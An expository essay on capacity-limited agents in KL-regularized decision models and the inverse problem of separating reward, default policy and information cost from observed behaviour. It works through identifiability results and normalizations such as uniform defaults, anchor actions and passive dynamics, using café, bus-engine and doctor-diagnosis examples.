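# Telling reward, default policy and information cost apart in the behaviour of capacity-limited agents

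## The model: a reward, a default policy and a cost of departing from it

A capacity-limited agent is a person, animal or machine that cannot process all the information bearing on its choices. Economists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers often describe such an agent with the same small model. The agent seeks reward. When it gives a choice no thought, it follows a default policy, which is a pattern of action, and it incurs a cost, measured in units of information, for departing from that policy. The reward, default policy and information cost together produce its behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, and it is an open question how much that reveals about each of the three.

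A person who orders the same sandwich at the same café most days may like it best. She may instead order it from habit, and would choose the soup if she gave the menu a minute. Or she may know that she slightly prefers the soup on some days, but think the difference is too small to justify working out which days. Her receipts look the same in each case. But if the café drops the sandwich, she loses something if she loves it, whereas she may end up with a meal she likes more if she ordered it from habit. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) similarly argue in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that valid predictions about a changed environment depend on knowing the agent's actual reward, not just any reward that reproduces its behaviour.

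### The objective

A state, s, is the situation the agent faces, and an action, a, is something it can do there. A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward, r(s,a), is how much action a in state s is worth to the agent before subtracting any information cost. Each action leads to a next state, s', with some probability. The agent discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. The default policy, π0(a|s), gives the probabilities the agent follows when its choice incurs no information cost.

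The model also needs a measure of how far the agent's policy departs from its default. The usual one is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which averages, over the actions the agent takes, the logarithm of how much likelier each action has become than it was under the default:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ_a π(a|s) log [ π(a|s) / π0(a|s) ]

The departure is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Suppose the lunch default is 80% sandwich and 20% soup. Ordering soup every day is then a departure of log(1/0.2), or 1.61 nats. Ordering the sandwich every day is a departure of only log(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats, so always making the same choice is a small departure when the default already favours that choice.

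The information cost, λ, is the price of each nat in units of reward. The agent chooses the policy that maximizes expected discounted reward minus λ times the divergence:

E [ Σ_t γ^t ( r(s_t,a_t) − λ KL(π(·|s_t)‖π0(·|s_t)) ) ]

This objective appears under many names. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) lists it among planning methods as the KL-regularized planner. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* (Piray and Daw, 2021) uses the same penalty in a model of the brain, where biases toward the default policy represent habits and other prepotent responses.

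### The solution for a single choice

When nothing follows from the choice, the objective has an exact solution, which Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, derive by way of free energy. A shorter route needs only algebra. Drop the state from the notation and define

Z = Σ_a π0(a) exp(r(a)/λ)  and  π*(a) = π0(a) exp(r(a)/λ) / Z

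Since r(a) = λ log exp(r(a)/λ), the objective rearranges as follows:

Σ_a π(a) r(a) − λ KL(π‖π0) = λ log Z − λ KL(π‖π*)

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy, and the second is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*. So the best policy is π* itself:

π(a|s) ∝ π0(a|s) exp(r(s,a)/λ)

The agent starts from its default and reweights each action by an exponential of its reward.

If the soup is worth one unit more than the sandwich, the default is still 80/20 and λ = 1, then under the formula she orders the sandwich on about 60% of days, although she prefers the soup. Ordering soup every day would give a reward of 1 at a cost of 1.61, a net loss. Following the default would give a reward of 0.20 at no cost. The 60/40 mixture gives a reward of 0.40 at a cost of 0.11, for a net of about 0.30, which is the most she can get.

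Comparing two actions, a and b, removes Z and gives the log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

log [ π(a|s) / π(b|s) ] = [ r(s,a) − r(s,b) ] / λ + log [ π0(a|s) / π0(b|s) ]

One term comes from reward, scaled by the price of information, and the other comes from the default.

As λ approaches zero, the reward term outweighs the default and the agent takes the best action. As λ grows, the reward term vanishes and the agent follows its default. In the lunch example, the sandwich share is 7% at λ = 0.25, 60% at λ = 1 and 77% at λ = 5, approaching the default's 80%. If two actions tie for best, the default still determines how the probability is divided between them, however small λ is. An action with zero probability under the default keeps zero probability, because choosing it would make the divergence infinite. *Online Markov decision processes with Kullback-Leibler control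 cost* (2014) describes this as a useful property of the cost, since it automatically rules out impossible moves. In the study of habits, however, it is a strong assumption that no finite reward can lead an agent to take an action its default excludes.

### Choices with consequences

Most choices also change what the agent can do next. Perhaps the sandwich comes with a stamp toward a free lunch. The value function, v(s), collects such effects: it is the expected discounted reward, net of information costs, from state s onward under the best policy. An action is then worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of where it leads, r(s,a) + γE[v(s')]. Within a single state the agent faces the one-step problem again, with this sum in place of r(s,a). The earlier working therefore carries over, and the maximum, λ log Z(s), is v(s). Taking logarithms of the solution gives

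λ log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + λ log π0(a|s) + γE[v(s')] − v(s)

This equation combines two published ones. Ortega and Braun's recursion has a default but no discounting, and the corresponding equation in Cao and colleagues has discounting but no separate default. The last term, v(s), is the same for every action in a state, so it only makes the probabilities sum to one and cancels from the log odds. The term γE[v(s')] does not cancel when actions lead to different states, so a choice can also reflect future value, as when a person chooses a sandwich for the stamp that comes with it.

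The equation without a separate default is the special case in which the default is uniform. If π0 gives each of n actions probability 1/n, the divergence becomes log n − H(π), where H(π) = −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random it is. Subtracting λ times the divergence from the reward is then the same as adding λH(π) and subtracting the constant λ log n, which doesn't affect the agent's choices as long as every state offers the same number of actions. The result is the entropy-regularized decision process that Cao and colleagues study. Its optimal policy gives every action positive probability, and a higher λ makes the probabilities more even. In Piray and Daw's illustration with two options and an even default, the best policy takes the better option with probability 0.73, which is what the formula gives when the difference in reward equals λ.

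### Where the model comes from

Economists came to this kind of model while trying to explain why prices and spending respond to news with a delay. *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) showed that a limit on information processing could play much the same role as the adjustment costs in standard models. In Sims's theory, actions can depend on observations only through a channel of finite Shannon capacity, which caps how much information gets through. *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) describes the bottleneck as a manager's own attention, and she receives the signals most valuable to her that fit within it. Sims limits the mutual information between state and action, which is how much an observer could learn about one from the other. The resulting choice rule has the same exponential form as the one above, with the agent's own average choice probabilities in place of π0.

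Engineers started from physical systems that have their own dynamics when nobody controls them. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) sets out Todorov's formulation, in which the controller directly chooses the probabilities of the next state. Without a restriction it would always jump to the state with the lowest cost, so the formulation adds a cost equal to the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the chosen probabilities from the "passive" dynamics, the system's behaviour when left alone. Piray and Daw give the example of a rocket in a gravitational field, whose thrusters burn fuel to change its path. In their own model, the passive dynamics become a default policy, which is more like a habit than like gravity.

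Ortega and Braun begin with a gas molecule in a box. Pushing it into a fraction p of the volume takes work proportional to −log p, and they treat a decision as the same kind of change, from a default distribution to a final one. They also show from axioms that the cost of narrowing down the possibilities must be proportional to −log p if it depends only on the probability p, adds up over successive steps and rises as p falls. That explains why the model uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence rather than another measure of distance.

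The axioms do not show that real agents face such a cost. In *Rational Inattention*, a review of the economic literature, Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) defend the logarithmic cost as a benchmark but doubt that it holds everywhere. In perceptual experiments, people find it much harder to tell 49 balls from 51 than 10 from 90. A cost based only on entropy treats the two tasks as equally hard, because each involves telling one possibility from another.

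An old objection to theories of this type is that an agent too limited to find the best action would have to solve a harder problem, finding the best action net of thinking costs. Ortega and Braun reply that the agent need not reason about its limits. It can draw options at random, keep the best one so far and stop when its resources run out. Its choice probabilities would then have roughly the form the model predicts, with the number of draws corresponding to 1/λ. Maćkowiak and colleagues likewise treat their theory as an "as-if" account, best suited to decisions that people repeat often, such as what to have for lunch.

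### Capacity and price

Sims imposed a fixed ceiling on information, while most later work in economics penalizes its use at a fixed rate. The two approaches are easy to confuse because they give the same formula. Suppose the agent maximizes expected reward subject to an average divergence of at most C nats. The standard method attaches a multiplier to the constraint, and the multiplier enters the solution exactly where λ does. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) describes the same procedure for policies with a ceiling on the mutual information between state and action; as the ceiling rises, behaviour approaches the reward-maximizing policy. In a single, unchanging task, every binding capacity therefore has an equivalent penalty rate.

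The equivalence no longer holds when the task changes, because under a fixed capacity λ depends on the task. If the stakes at lunch double, the soup is worth two units more than the sandwich. An agent with λ fixed at 1 then chooses the sandwich 35% of the time instead of 60%, since thinking has become more worthwhile. An agent with a fixed capacity of 0.11 nats was already using all of it, so it still chooses the sandwich 60% of the time, and its implied λ doubles to 2.

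A shared capacity also makes unrelated decisions depend on each other. If something else needs attention, the implied λ rises and the choice of lunch moves back toward the default, even if nothing about lunch has changed. Maćkowiak and colleagues cite an example from finance in which investors with a fixed capacity shift attention from a healthy market to a distressed one, and so spread the distress from one to the other. If λ were fixed instead of capacity, the two markets would be independent.

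### The inverse problem

The model above derives a policy from a reward, a default policy and a cost, and the inverse problem is to recover those three from the policy. Jarrett and colleagues warn that an analyst can infer nothing useful from behaviour alone without some assumption about how the agent plans or what drives it. The model already assumes a good deal about how the agent plans, but how much an observer can learn under those assumptions remains open.

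An observer can fall short in two ways, only one of which depends on the amount of data. Someone who watches 60 lunches and counts 36 sandwiches can estimate the true share with a standard error of about six percentage points. Watching 6,000 lunches would cut that to about 0.6. More generally, Cao and colleagues note that observed frequencies converge on the policy if every state keeps recurring and the policy stays the same. They therefore assume that the observer knows the policy exactly.

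A quantity is identified if perfect knowledge of the behaviour being considered determines it uniquely. Behaviour at several cafés might therefore identify a quantity that behaviour at one café does not. If a quantity is not identified, more observations of the same kind cannot help. In the lunch example, we could learn from unlimited receipts that the log odds of sandwich over soup are 0.39, but not that this number is a default term of 1.39 minus a reward term of 1. A person with no default leaning and a mild liking for sandwiches would leave the same receipts.

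## What behaviour in one setting leaves undetermined

The café receipts fit more than one mix of habit and liking, and so does behaviour in every problem the model covers, however many states and actions it has. Behaviour also does not determine the units of the agent's reward or how much of that reward comes now rather than later. This is true even if the observer knows the policy exactly, knows where each action leads, and is right that the agent maximizes reward net of an information cost.

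### Trading reward against the default

Write out the divergence, and the objective becomes the expected discounted sum of

r(s,a) − λ log π(a|s) + λ log π0(a|s)

over the actions the agent takes. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) expands the training objective of a language model in the same way. The reward and the log default both depend only on the state and the action, and they enter only as a sum. A new reward can therefore absorb the default:

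r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + λ log π0(a|s)

An agent with reward r̃ and a uniform default has the same objective as the original agent, apart from a constant (λ times the log of the number of actions), so it follows the same policy. In the lunch example, with λ = 1, the new reward is 0 + log 0.8 = −0.22 for the sandwich and 1 + log 0.2 = −0.61 for the soup. A customer with these rewards and a uniform default prefers the sandwich by 0.39, but she orders each dish with the same probability as the original customer, who prefers the soup by one unit.

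The new default need not be uniform. Any default π0′ that gives every action some probability can replace π0 if λ log π0 − λ log π0′ is added to the reward, because the sum of the reward and λ times the log default probability then stays the same. The only exception is an action that π0 excludes, since its new reward would have to be minus infinity.

Engineers use this equivalence on purpose. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) study language models whose default is an existing "reference model", and show that adding λ(α − 1) log π0 to the reward has the same effect as raising the default to the power α and rescaling it to sum to one. With α = 2, an 80/20 default becomes 94/6. With α = 0, the default becomes uniform and drops out of the problem, and a negative α favours whatever the default made rare. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020)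 says that π0 can be seen as a constraint, a regularizer or a shaping reward. A designer can pick whichever description is convenient, but an observer who wants to know what the agent likes can't, because the descriptions imply different preferences.

The objectives before and after the swap agree for every policy, not just the best one, so they would still agree if actions had different consequences. Changing only those consequences therefore cannot distinguish the reward from the default.

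### The scale of reward

Multiplying the reward and the information cost λ by the same positive number c leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because it multiplies the whole objective by c. The value function is also multiplied by c. The formula for the optimal policy in Cao and colleagues divides both the reward and the value terms by λ, so c cancels. Someone who prefers soup by ten units and has a λ of ten units per nat therefore makes the same choices as someone who prefers it by one unit and has a λ of one unit per nat. Those choices can't distinguish a strong preference with a high information cost from a weak preference with a low one.

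Some of this is only a choice of units. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) sets λ = 1 throughout, which loses nothing for a single agent in a single setting. But if an analyst sets λ = 1 for two people whose information costs differ, that difference will appear as a difference in the scale of their inferred rewards. If the reward is in dollars, λ is a price in dollars per nat, and the choice probabilities alone do not reveal it.

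We can't even tell from behaviour whether λ is an information cost. Economists' dynamic discrete choice models describe an agent that always takes the best option, but whose payoff from each option includes a random shock that the observer cannot see. Kang proves that if the shocks follow a particular bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution, with unit scale and mean zero), this agent's choice probabilities are the same as those of an entropy-regularized agent with λ = 1. An observer who has only records of states, actions and next states therefore cannot tell the two agents apart. The customer who orders soup on 40% of days may be limiting how much she thinks about lunch, or she may think it through fully every day and want soup on 40% of them.

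### Present reward and future value

When actions affect later states, the observer must also separate an action's immediate reward from the value of the states it leads to. Cao and colleagues work out how much this leaves undetermined. Their agent has a uniform default policy, in the form of an entropy bonus, and their observer knows the policy, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and λ.

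Their Theorem 1 starts from a policy π that gives every action positive probability, together with any function v that assigns a number to each state. For each such v, there is exactly one reward that makes π the optimal policy and v its value function:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')]

The observer can choose the value of every state arbitrarily, and some reward will fit.

There can be at most one such reward, because the formula is just the earlier equation for log π, rearranged and without the default term. The rest of the proof has to show that an agent with this reward really would have v as its value function. Call its true value function V, and let g(s) = (V(s) − v(s))/λ. The true value function satisfies

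V(s) = λ log Σ_a exp( (r(s,a) + γE[V(s')]) / λ )

Substituting the reward and simplifying gives

exp g(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) exp( γE[g(s')] )

At the state where g reaches its maximum M, the right-hand side is at most exp(γM), because no average of g can exceed M. Hence M ≤ γM, and because γ is below 1, M cannot be positive. The same comparison at the state where g is smallest shows that the minimum cannot be negative. So g is zero everywhere, V equals v, and the optimal policy is π. Cao and colleagues reach the same result with Jensen's inequality. The argument also works for any other known default if we subtract λ log π0(a|s) from the reward.

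The stamp toward a free lunch illustrates this freedom. Suppose the analyst assumes that the café customer has a uniform default, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. If holding a stamp is worth nothing to her, the difference in reward accounts for all of the 0.39 log odds, and she likes the sandwich better. If holding a stamp is worth one unit, the stamp adds 0.9 to the log odds of choosing the sandwich, so the reward gap must be 0.39 − 0.9 = −0.51. She would then rather eat soup today but orders the sandwich for the stamp. Setting v to zero everywhere gives the simplest fit, r = λ log π, which is the reward of an agent that never needs to look ahead. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods for inferring rewards tacitly make this choice.

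Kang credits the result to Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it for discrete choice models in 2002, before the machine-learning literature on it appeared. In Kang's restatement, any two rewards produce the same policy if and only if their difference has the form Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s')] for some function Φ of the state. Adding such a term to a reward is called potential shaping.

The ambiguity also doesn't depend much on the details of the agent. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) finds the same ambiguity in a Boltzmann-rational agent, which computes the long-run value of each action as if it would choose optimally from then on, then picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of that value. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves the matching result for entropy-regularized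 agents. Both papers take the agent's degree of randomness as given. They also allow rewards to depend on the next state, which adds to the ambiguity because reward can be moved between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward.

The same ambiguity arises with continuous states and actions over a finite number of steps, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) show in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. When the reward is built from a fixed list of features, the squared error of their estimate shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of observed trajectories. This error measure ignores changes in the reward that leave behaviour the same, which more data cannot reveal.

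Knowing an agent's default policy isn't enough to determine its absolute level of reward. *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (Ortega, 2026) considers an agent that starts from a known default and shifts its behaviour when information arrives, under the strong assumption that the shift is exactly a Bayesian update. From this shift, an analyst can infer how strongly the information favours one action over another in the same context. But the analyst can add any amount to every reward in that context, and the same amount to the context's value, without changing the predicted behaviour. So even if we know the customer's default, her choice of dish doesn't show whether she enjoys having lunch at the café.

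An agent without limits would reveal even less. If λ is zero and one action is best in each state, the agent always takes that action, so an observer learns which action is best but not by how much. Cao and colleagues note that, without limits, a constant reward fits any behaviour because it makes every action optimal. The randomness of a limited agent's choices carries information about how much better one action is than another.

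### Counting the unknowns

Let S be the number of states and A the number of actions in each. The reward consists of SA numbers. The policy gives only S(A − 1), because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. Cao and colleagues subtract the second count from the first and find S free numbers, which are the values of the S states. With ten states and four actions in each, the observer has 30 numbers from which to infer 40 rewards, so 10 remain free.

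That case is favourable because λ is known and the default is uniform. If neither is known, the default adds S(A − 1) unknowns and λ adds one, for a total of SA + S(A − 1) + 1. The policy provides only S(A − 1) observed numbers, so SA + 1 unknowns remain undetermined. In the example, there are 71 unknowns and 30 observed numbers, which leaves 41 undetermined. Theorem 1 confirms this count. The analyst can choose any positive default, any λ and any value for each state, which makes S(A − 1) + 1 + S = SA + 1 free choices, and exactly one reward then fits the observed policy.

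The number left over is one more than the number of rewards, and there is a simple reason. The analyst can choose the entire reward, and λ too, and still find a default that fits. For a single choice, that default is

π0(a) ∝ π(a) exp(−r(a)/λ)

which simply undoes the reweighting by reward. With consequences, the reward in the exponent also needs the discounted value of the next state, and the values solve

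v(s) = −λ log Σ_a π(a|s) exp( −(r(s,a) + γE[v(s')]) / λ )

This equation has exactly one solution, because discounting shrinks the difference between any two candidate solutions by at least the factor γ. In this model, a policy observed in one setting is therefore consistent with every finite reward, provided the policy gives every action positive probability.

Some fits are hard to believe. If the café customer preferred soup by ten units at λ = 1, her default would have to favour the sandwich by about 32,000 to 1. An analyst might reasonably dismiss that fit, but would need evidence other than the receipts to do so.

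### The preference agent and the habit agent

The smallest example needs one state and two options, A and B, with no consequences beyond the choice itself. An agent picks A 80% of the time, so the log odds are log(0.8/0.2) = 1.386. Rearranging the formula for the log odds gives the reward gap, r(A) − r(B), for any assumed default:

r(A) − r(B) = λ ( 1.386 − log [ π0(A) / π0(B) ] )

Three defaults give three accounts of the same behaviour.

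| Agent | Default probability of A | Log odds of the default | Reward gap, λ = 1 | Reward gap, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference agent | 50% | 0 | +1.386 | +2.773 |
| Pure default | 80% | 1.386 | 0 | 0 |
| Habit agent | 90% | 2.197 | −0.811 | −1.622 |

The preference agent's default favours neither option, and it picks A because it prefers A. A pure-default agent is indifferent between the options. The habit agent prefers B, but its default favours A so heavily that it still picks A four times out of five.

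The preference agent and the habit agent even shift their choices in opposite directions. At λ = 1, the preference agent uses 0.19 nats per choice to move toward A, from 50% to 80%. The habit agent uses 0.04 nats per choice to move away from A, from 90% to 80%. The observer sees only the final 80%, and so cannot tell which way either agent moved.

The last two columns show that λ affects the size of the gap but never its sign. The sign depends only on whether the agent picks A more or less often than its default would. An observer of this choice therefore needs to know the default accurately to learn which option the agent prefers. The agent prefers B if the true default is 81% and A if it is 79%.

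### Which conclusions survive

All three accounts predict that the agent will pick A on about 80 of the next 100 occasions if the options, stakes, default and information cost stay the same. For some purposes, an observer needs only that prediction. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) distinguishes two uses of inferred rewards. In imitation learning, where the goal is to reproduce what the agent does, a wrong reward is acceptable as long as it helps with the imitation. The reward has to be right for preference elicitation, where the goal is to learn what a person wants.

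Predictions about a changed setting are less reliable. In one of Kang's examples, a marketing analyst sees which coupons customers redeemed and wants to predict how they will respond to a new offer. If habit drove the old purchases, a model based on preference can fit them perfectly and still mispredict the response to the new offer. Cao and colleagues connect this problem to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules change when policy changes, so a model fitted to the old rules can mislead the policymaker. A changed setting can also provide evidence. Theorem 2 of Cao and colleagues recovers the reward up to a constant from behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, again assuming that λ is known and the default policy is uniform.

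Advice depends on the sign of the gap. Suppose an assistant with no information cost chooses for the agent, using the reward the analyst inferred. It will always pick A for the preference agent and B for the habit agent. At λ = 1, always getting B would lower the preference agent's reward by 1.11 units per choice from its current level and raise the habit agent's by 0.65. Removing option A would have the same effects on reward. The agent's past choices are equally consistent with the removal harming the agent and helping it.

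Uncertainty about whether the reward is present or future matters less here. Potential shaping changes the value of every policy from a given state by the same amount, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove, so it never changes which policy is best in the setting where the observer watched the agent. Rescaling the reward doesn't change that either. If the café customer's default is uniform, ordering the sandwich is better for her whether she wants the sandwich or the stamp, but her default is unknown, and a different one could reverse this advice.

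Even that reassurance depends on the agent discounting the future at a constant rate. Skalse and Abate study agents that discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), which many behavioural studies find describes people better. In their example, k = 1 and the agent gets a reward of −1 for buying a gym membership, −16 for exercising and 30 from the benefits of exercise, each one step after the last. Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the agent signs up. Once it has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so it goes home instead. The best plan therefore depends on when the agent evaluates it, and Skalse and Abate show that the behaviour of such agents is generally not enough to identify the correct optimal policy.

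## First view: fix the default and the cost by assumption

An analyst who has data on behaviour from only one setting can assume a default policy, an information cost and whatever else the calculation needs, and then work out the one reward that fits the behaviour. Economists and machine-learning researchers have worked this way for decades, for good reasons.

Any reading of the choices needs some assumption. Even someone who treats the café receipts as a plain record of what the customer likes has assumed a uniform default. Stating that assumption lets a critic try others: a reward gap of 0.39 in favour of the sandwich under an even default becomes −1 under an 80/20 default. Some of the missing quantities are also more like units than facts. The zero point for rewards, for example, is a convention, as sea level is for height. And a wrong choice doesn't affect predictions while the setting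 stays the same, so a café owner can still predict how much bread to buy next month.

Jarrett and colleagues go further and deny that these choices are assumptions about the agent. The analyst claims only that a doctor acts as if his brain contained a default policy and an information cost per nat, and she chooses the standard against which to describe him. Her description then has to be useful and still predict well.

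### A uniform default and a unit cost

In maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard way to infer rewards from demonstrations, the analyst assumes a uniform default policy and usually sets λ = 1, often without stating the value of λ. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) reports that earlier work often left λ out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to one, or used a single rule-of-thumb value for every kind of data.

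In the example with ten states and four actions, 41 numbers were undetermined. Fixing the default determines 30 of them and fixing λ determines one, which leaves the values of the ten states. So these two choices remove the trade between reward and default and the ambiguity of scale, but not the ambiguity between present reward and future value.

These assumptions also hide habit, because the inferred reward includes any bias in the true default. The pure-default agent and the habit agent both look like the preference agent.

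Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu and colleagues proposed in 2017, is an attempt to learn the split between present reward and future value. A classifier learns to tell the demonstrator's moves from those of a policy in training. Its score for a move has the form g(s) + γh(s') − h(s), where g is supposed to be the reward and h the value of a state. Kang shows that when training succeeds completely and each action has a certain outcome, the score is just log π(a|s), which the analyst could have read off the choice probabilities. Extracting a reward from it requires that:

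- the reward depends only on the state;
- each action leads to one certain next state;
- the states are sufficiently connected, and the data cover them;
- training reaches its exact optimum.

If any of these fails, the ambiguity returns. None of them bears on the default, which the method takes to be uniform throughout.

### A default measured with the controls off

Todorov's linearly solvable control uses the system's passive dynamics as a less arbitrary default. This choice is attractive because an engineer can measure the passive dynamics, for example by switching off a rocket's thrusters and observing its motion. Dvijotham and Todorov applied this formulation to the inverse problem in 2010.

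The formulation also separates present reward from future value, as a short derivation from the objective shows. Let p(s'|s) be the passive dynamics and π(s'|s) the observed transitions, and suppose that the reward r(s) depends only on the state. The controller chooses the next-state probabilities directly, so the one-step solution gives

λ log [ π(s'|s) / p(s'|s) ] = γv(s') − λ log Z(s),  where Z(s) = Σ_s' p(s'|s) exp(γv(s')/λ)

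The last term is the same for every next state. Comparing two states that the system can reach from s therefore gives the difference between their values. If such comparisons link all the states, the analyst knows v up to a constant, and

r(s) = v(s) − λ log Z(s)

gives the reward up to a constant. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method of this kind by Uchibe, which estimates the log ratio between the expert's transitions and the passive ones by logistic regression.

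The analyst still has to know λ and γ. The derivation also requires that the reward not depend on the action, and that the controller be free to choose any probability distribution over the next states that the passive dynamics allow. These are strong restrictions, though engineers can often justify both for a machine.

A person's passive dynamics are harder to specify than those of a rocket, which drifts under gravity when its engine is off. A café customer who gives lunch no thought still orders something, and the analyst doesn't know what that default order is. If he assumes that she orders at random by default, he will attribute her habit to the value of the states it leads to.

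### An anchor action

Econometricians who study dynamic choice fix part of the reward instead. In each state, they choose one action as the anchor and assume its reward is known, usually zero. Kang explains that in Rust's model of when to replace a bus engine, replacing the engine is the anchor action, and the model's specification includes the price of a new engine.

Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that an anchor is enough to determine every other reward, provided the analyst knows the policy, the transitions and the discount factor. Kang's version of the proof sets λ = 1, but it works for any known λ. Call the anchor a_s. Because its reward is zero, the equation for log π becomes

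v(s) = γE[v(s') | s, a_s] − λ log π(a_s|s)

Only v is still unknown, and discounting guarantees that it has exactly one solution. The analyst can then use v to calculate the reward of every other action from its choice probability.

Kang calls the anchor a normalization rather than a restriction because the model can still fit any pattern of preferences between actions. But if replacing an engine actually costs more in some states than in others, the inferred reward differs from the true one by a potential-shaping term. This term depends on the original transitions, so it no longer cancels when the transitions change, and the model can then mispredict behaviour.

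An anchor also does nothing about an unknown default. Putting the default back into the equation gives

v(s) = γE[v(s') | s, a_s] − λ log [ π(a_s|s) / π0(a_s|s) ]

Each positive default again gives exactly one solution for v, and so exactly one reward, but the analyst has no way to choose among these answers. In the two-option example with B as the anchor, the reward of A equals the reward gap, which was positive, zero or negative depending on the default. The anchor therefore fixes the zero point but does not determine the sign of A's reward. In the ten-state example, the anchors settle ten of the 41 open numbers, an assumed λ settles one more, and the remaining 30 specify the default.

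It makes no difference whether the anchor's reward is set by convention or measured. With λ known, the analyst could recover the default from measured rewards only if she had them for every action, and then she would have no rewards left to infer.

### The smallest reward that fits

Belomestny and colleagues keep the uniform default and a known λ, but choose the state values differently. Any value f(s) for each state is consistent with the policy, so they choose the f that minimizes the average squared reward over the states and actions the agent visits in the long run. There is always exactly one such f. They acknowledge that this step selects one representative of the rewards that fit the policy and doesn't show that the others are wrong.

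The selection gives every agent an average reward of zero. Adding a constant to f adds a constant to every reward, so if the average were not zero, some shift would make the squares smaller. If the café customer's default is uniform and λ = 1, a single choice of lunch gives her rewards of 0.16 for the sandwich and −0.23 for the soup. These rewards are the same whether lunch is the best part of her day or a chore, so an analyst can't use them to tell which of two people is better off.

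In exchange, the method is stable. The analyst first estimates the policy from data and then converts it into a reward, and Belomestny and colleagues prove that the conversion does not amplify the error in the policy, apart from a logarithmic factor. If the long-run values of actions have smoothness b over a d-dimensional state, the squared error falls roughly as N^(−2b/(2b+d)), where N is the number of observations. With b = 2, halving the squared error takes about four times as much data when d = 4 and about 32 times as much when d = 16. Belomestny and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors for a closely related family of rewards in which f is held fixed.

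Even when a normalization guarantees a unique answer, an algorithm may fail to find it. One natural approach is to choose the value estimates that minimize the squared difference between each estimate and the reward plus the discounted value of the next state in the data. Kang shows that when outcomes are random, this squared difference includes an extra term, γ² times the variance of the next state's value. The extra term differs between candidate solutions and doesn't shrink with more data, so the estimates that minimize the squared difference can be wrong. Two independent next states for the same state and action would be enough to correct for it, but a log of past behaviour normally contains only one.

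### Fixing the reward and learning the limits

Jarrett and colleagues instead fix the reward and ask how behaviour falls short of it. An investigator studying doctors, for example, can often say what the reward ought to be, because she can assign values to right and wrong diagnoses. Jarrett and colleagues call their worked example inverse bounded rational control.

Their agent doesn't observe the state directly. It holds beliefs about the state, uses a model of its environment to update them as evidence arrives, and then acts. It incurs three information costs, each with its own weight. The investigator can clamp some quantities (set them by hand) and learn the rest from behaviour. The experiments divide the quantities as follows.

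| Quantity | Role | In the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Worth of each action in each state | Clamped |
| Discount factor | Weight on later rewards | Clamped (0.95 in the simulation) |
| Default policy | Actions that cost no information | Clamped, uniform |
| Prior over models | Unbiased knowledge of how the environment works | Clamped, centred on the true or estimated model |
| Prior over beliefs | Baseline for measuring surprise | Clamped, uniform |
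| α, the same quantity as λ | Price of departing from the default policy | Learned |
| β | Price of departing from unbiased knowledge; a low positive value means optimism | Learned |
| η | Price of surprise when beliefs change; a high value means the agent adapts less | Learned |

In the simulation, half the patients have a disease. At each step the doctor can run a test, which is right 70% of the time and has a reward of −1, or stop and give a diagnosis, which has a reward of 10 if correct and −36 if wrong. Given 1,000 simulated cases per doctor, the method distinguished between doctors whose α was 0.00001, 0.5 and 10.

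The extra parameters are useful because the learned β and η distinguish two biased doctors who make the same mistake. Both tend to declare a patient diseased after two positive tests, when an unbiased doctor would wait for three. One is too optimistic about what the tests reveal and so overreacts to them, while the other reads the tests correctly but settles for less evidence.

Jarrett and colleagues then applied a standard reward-learning method to the same behaviour. This method assumes perfect rationality, so it attributes any bias to the reward. It estimated the penalty for a wrong diagnosis at 2.70 times the reward for a right one for the optimistic doctor, and 2.60 times for the other, with uncertainties of about 0.3. The true ratio was 3.60 for both, so two different biases had both been misread as the same indifference to error.

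That is a good argument for modelling an agent's limits. But the separation worked in a setting where the clamped values were correct, because the researchers had generated the behaviour from the same reward, default and priors that they later assumed. The opposite mistake is just as possible. An unbiased doctor who minds errors less will also stop early, and if the investigator has clamped the ratio at 3.60, only α, β and η can account for it, so the doctor's values will be mistaken for a bias.

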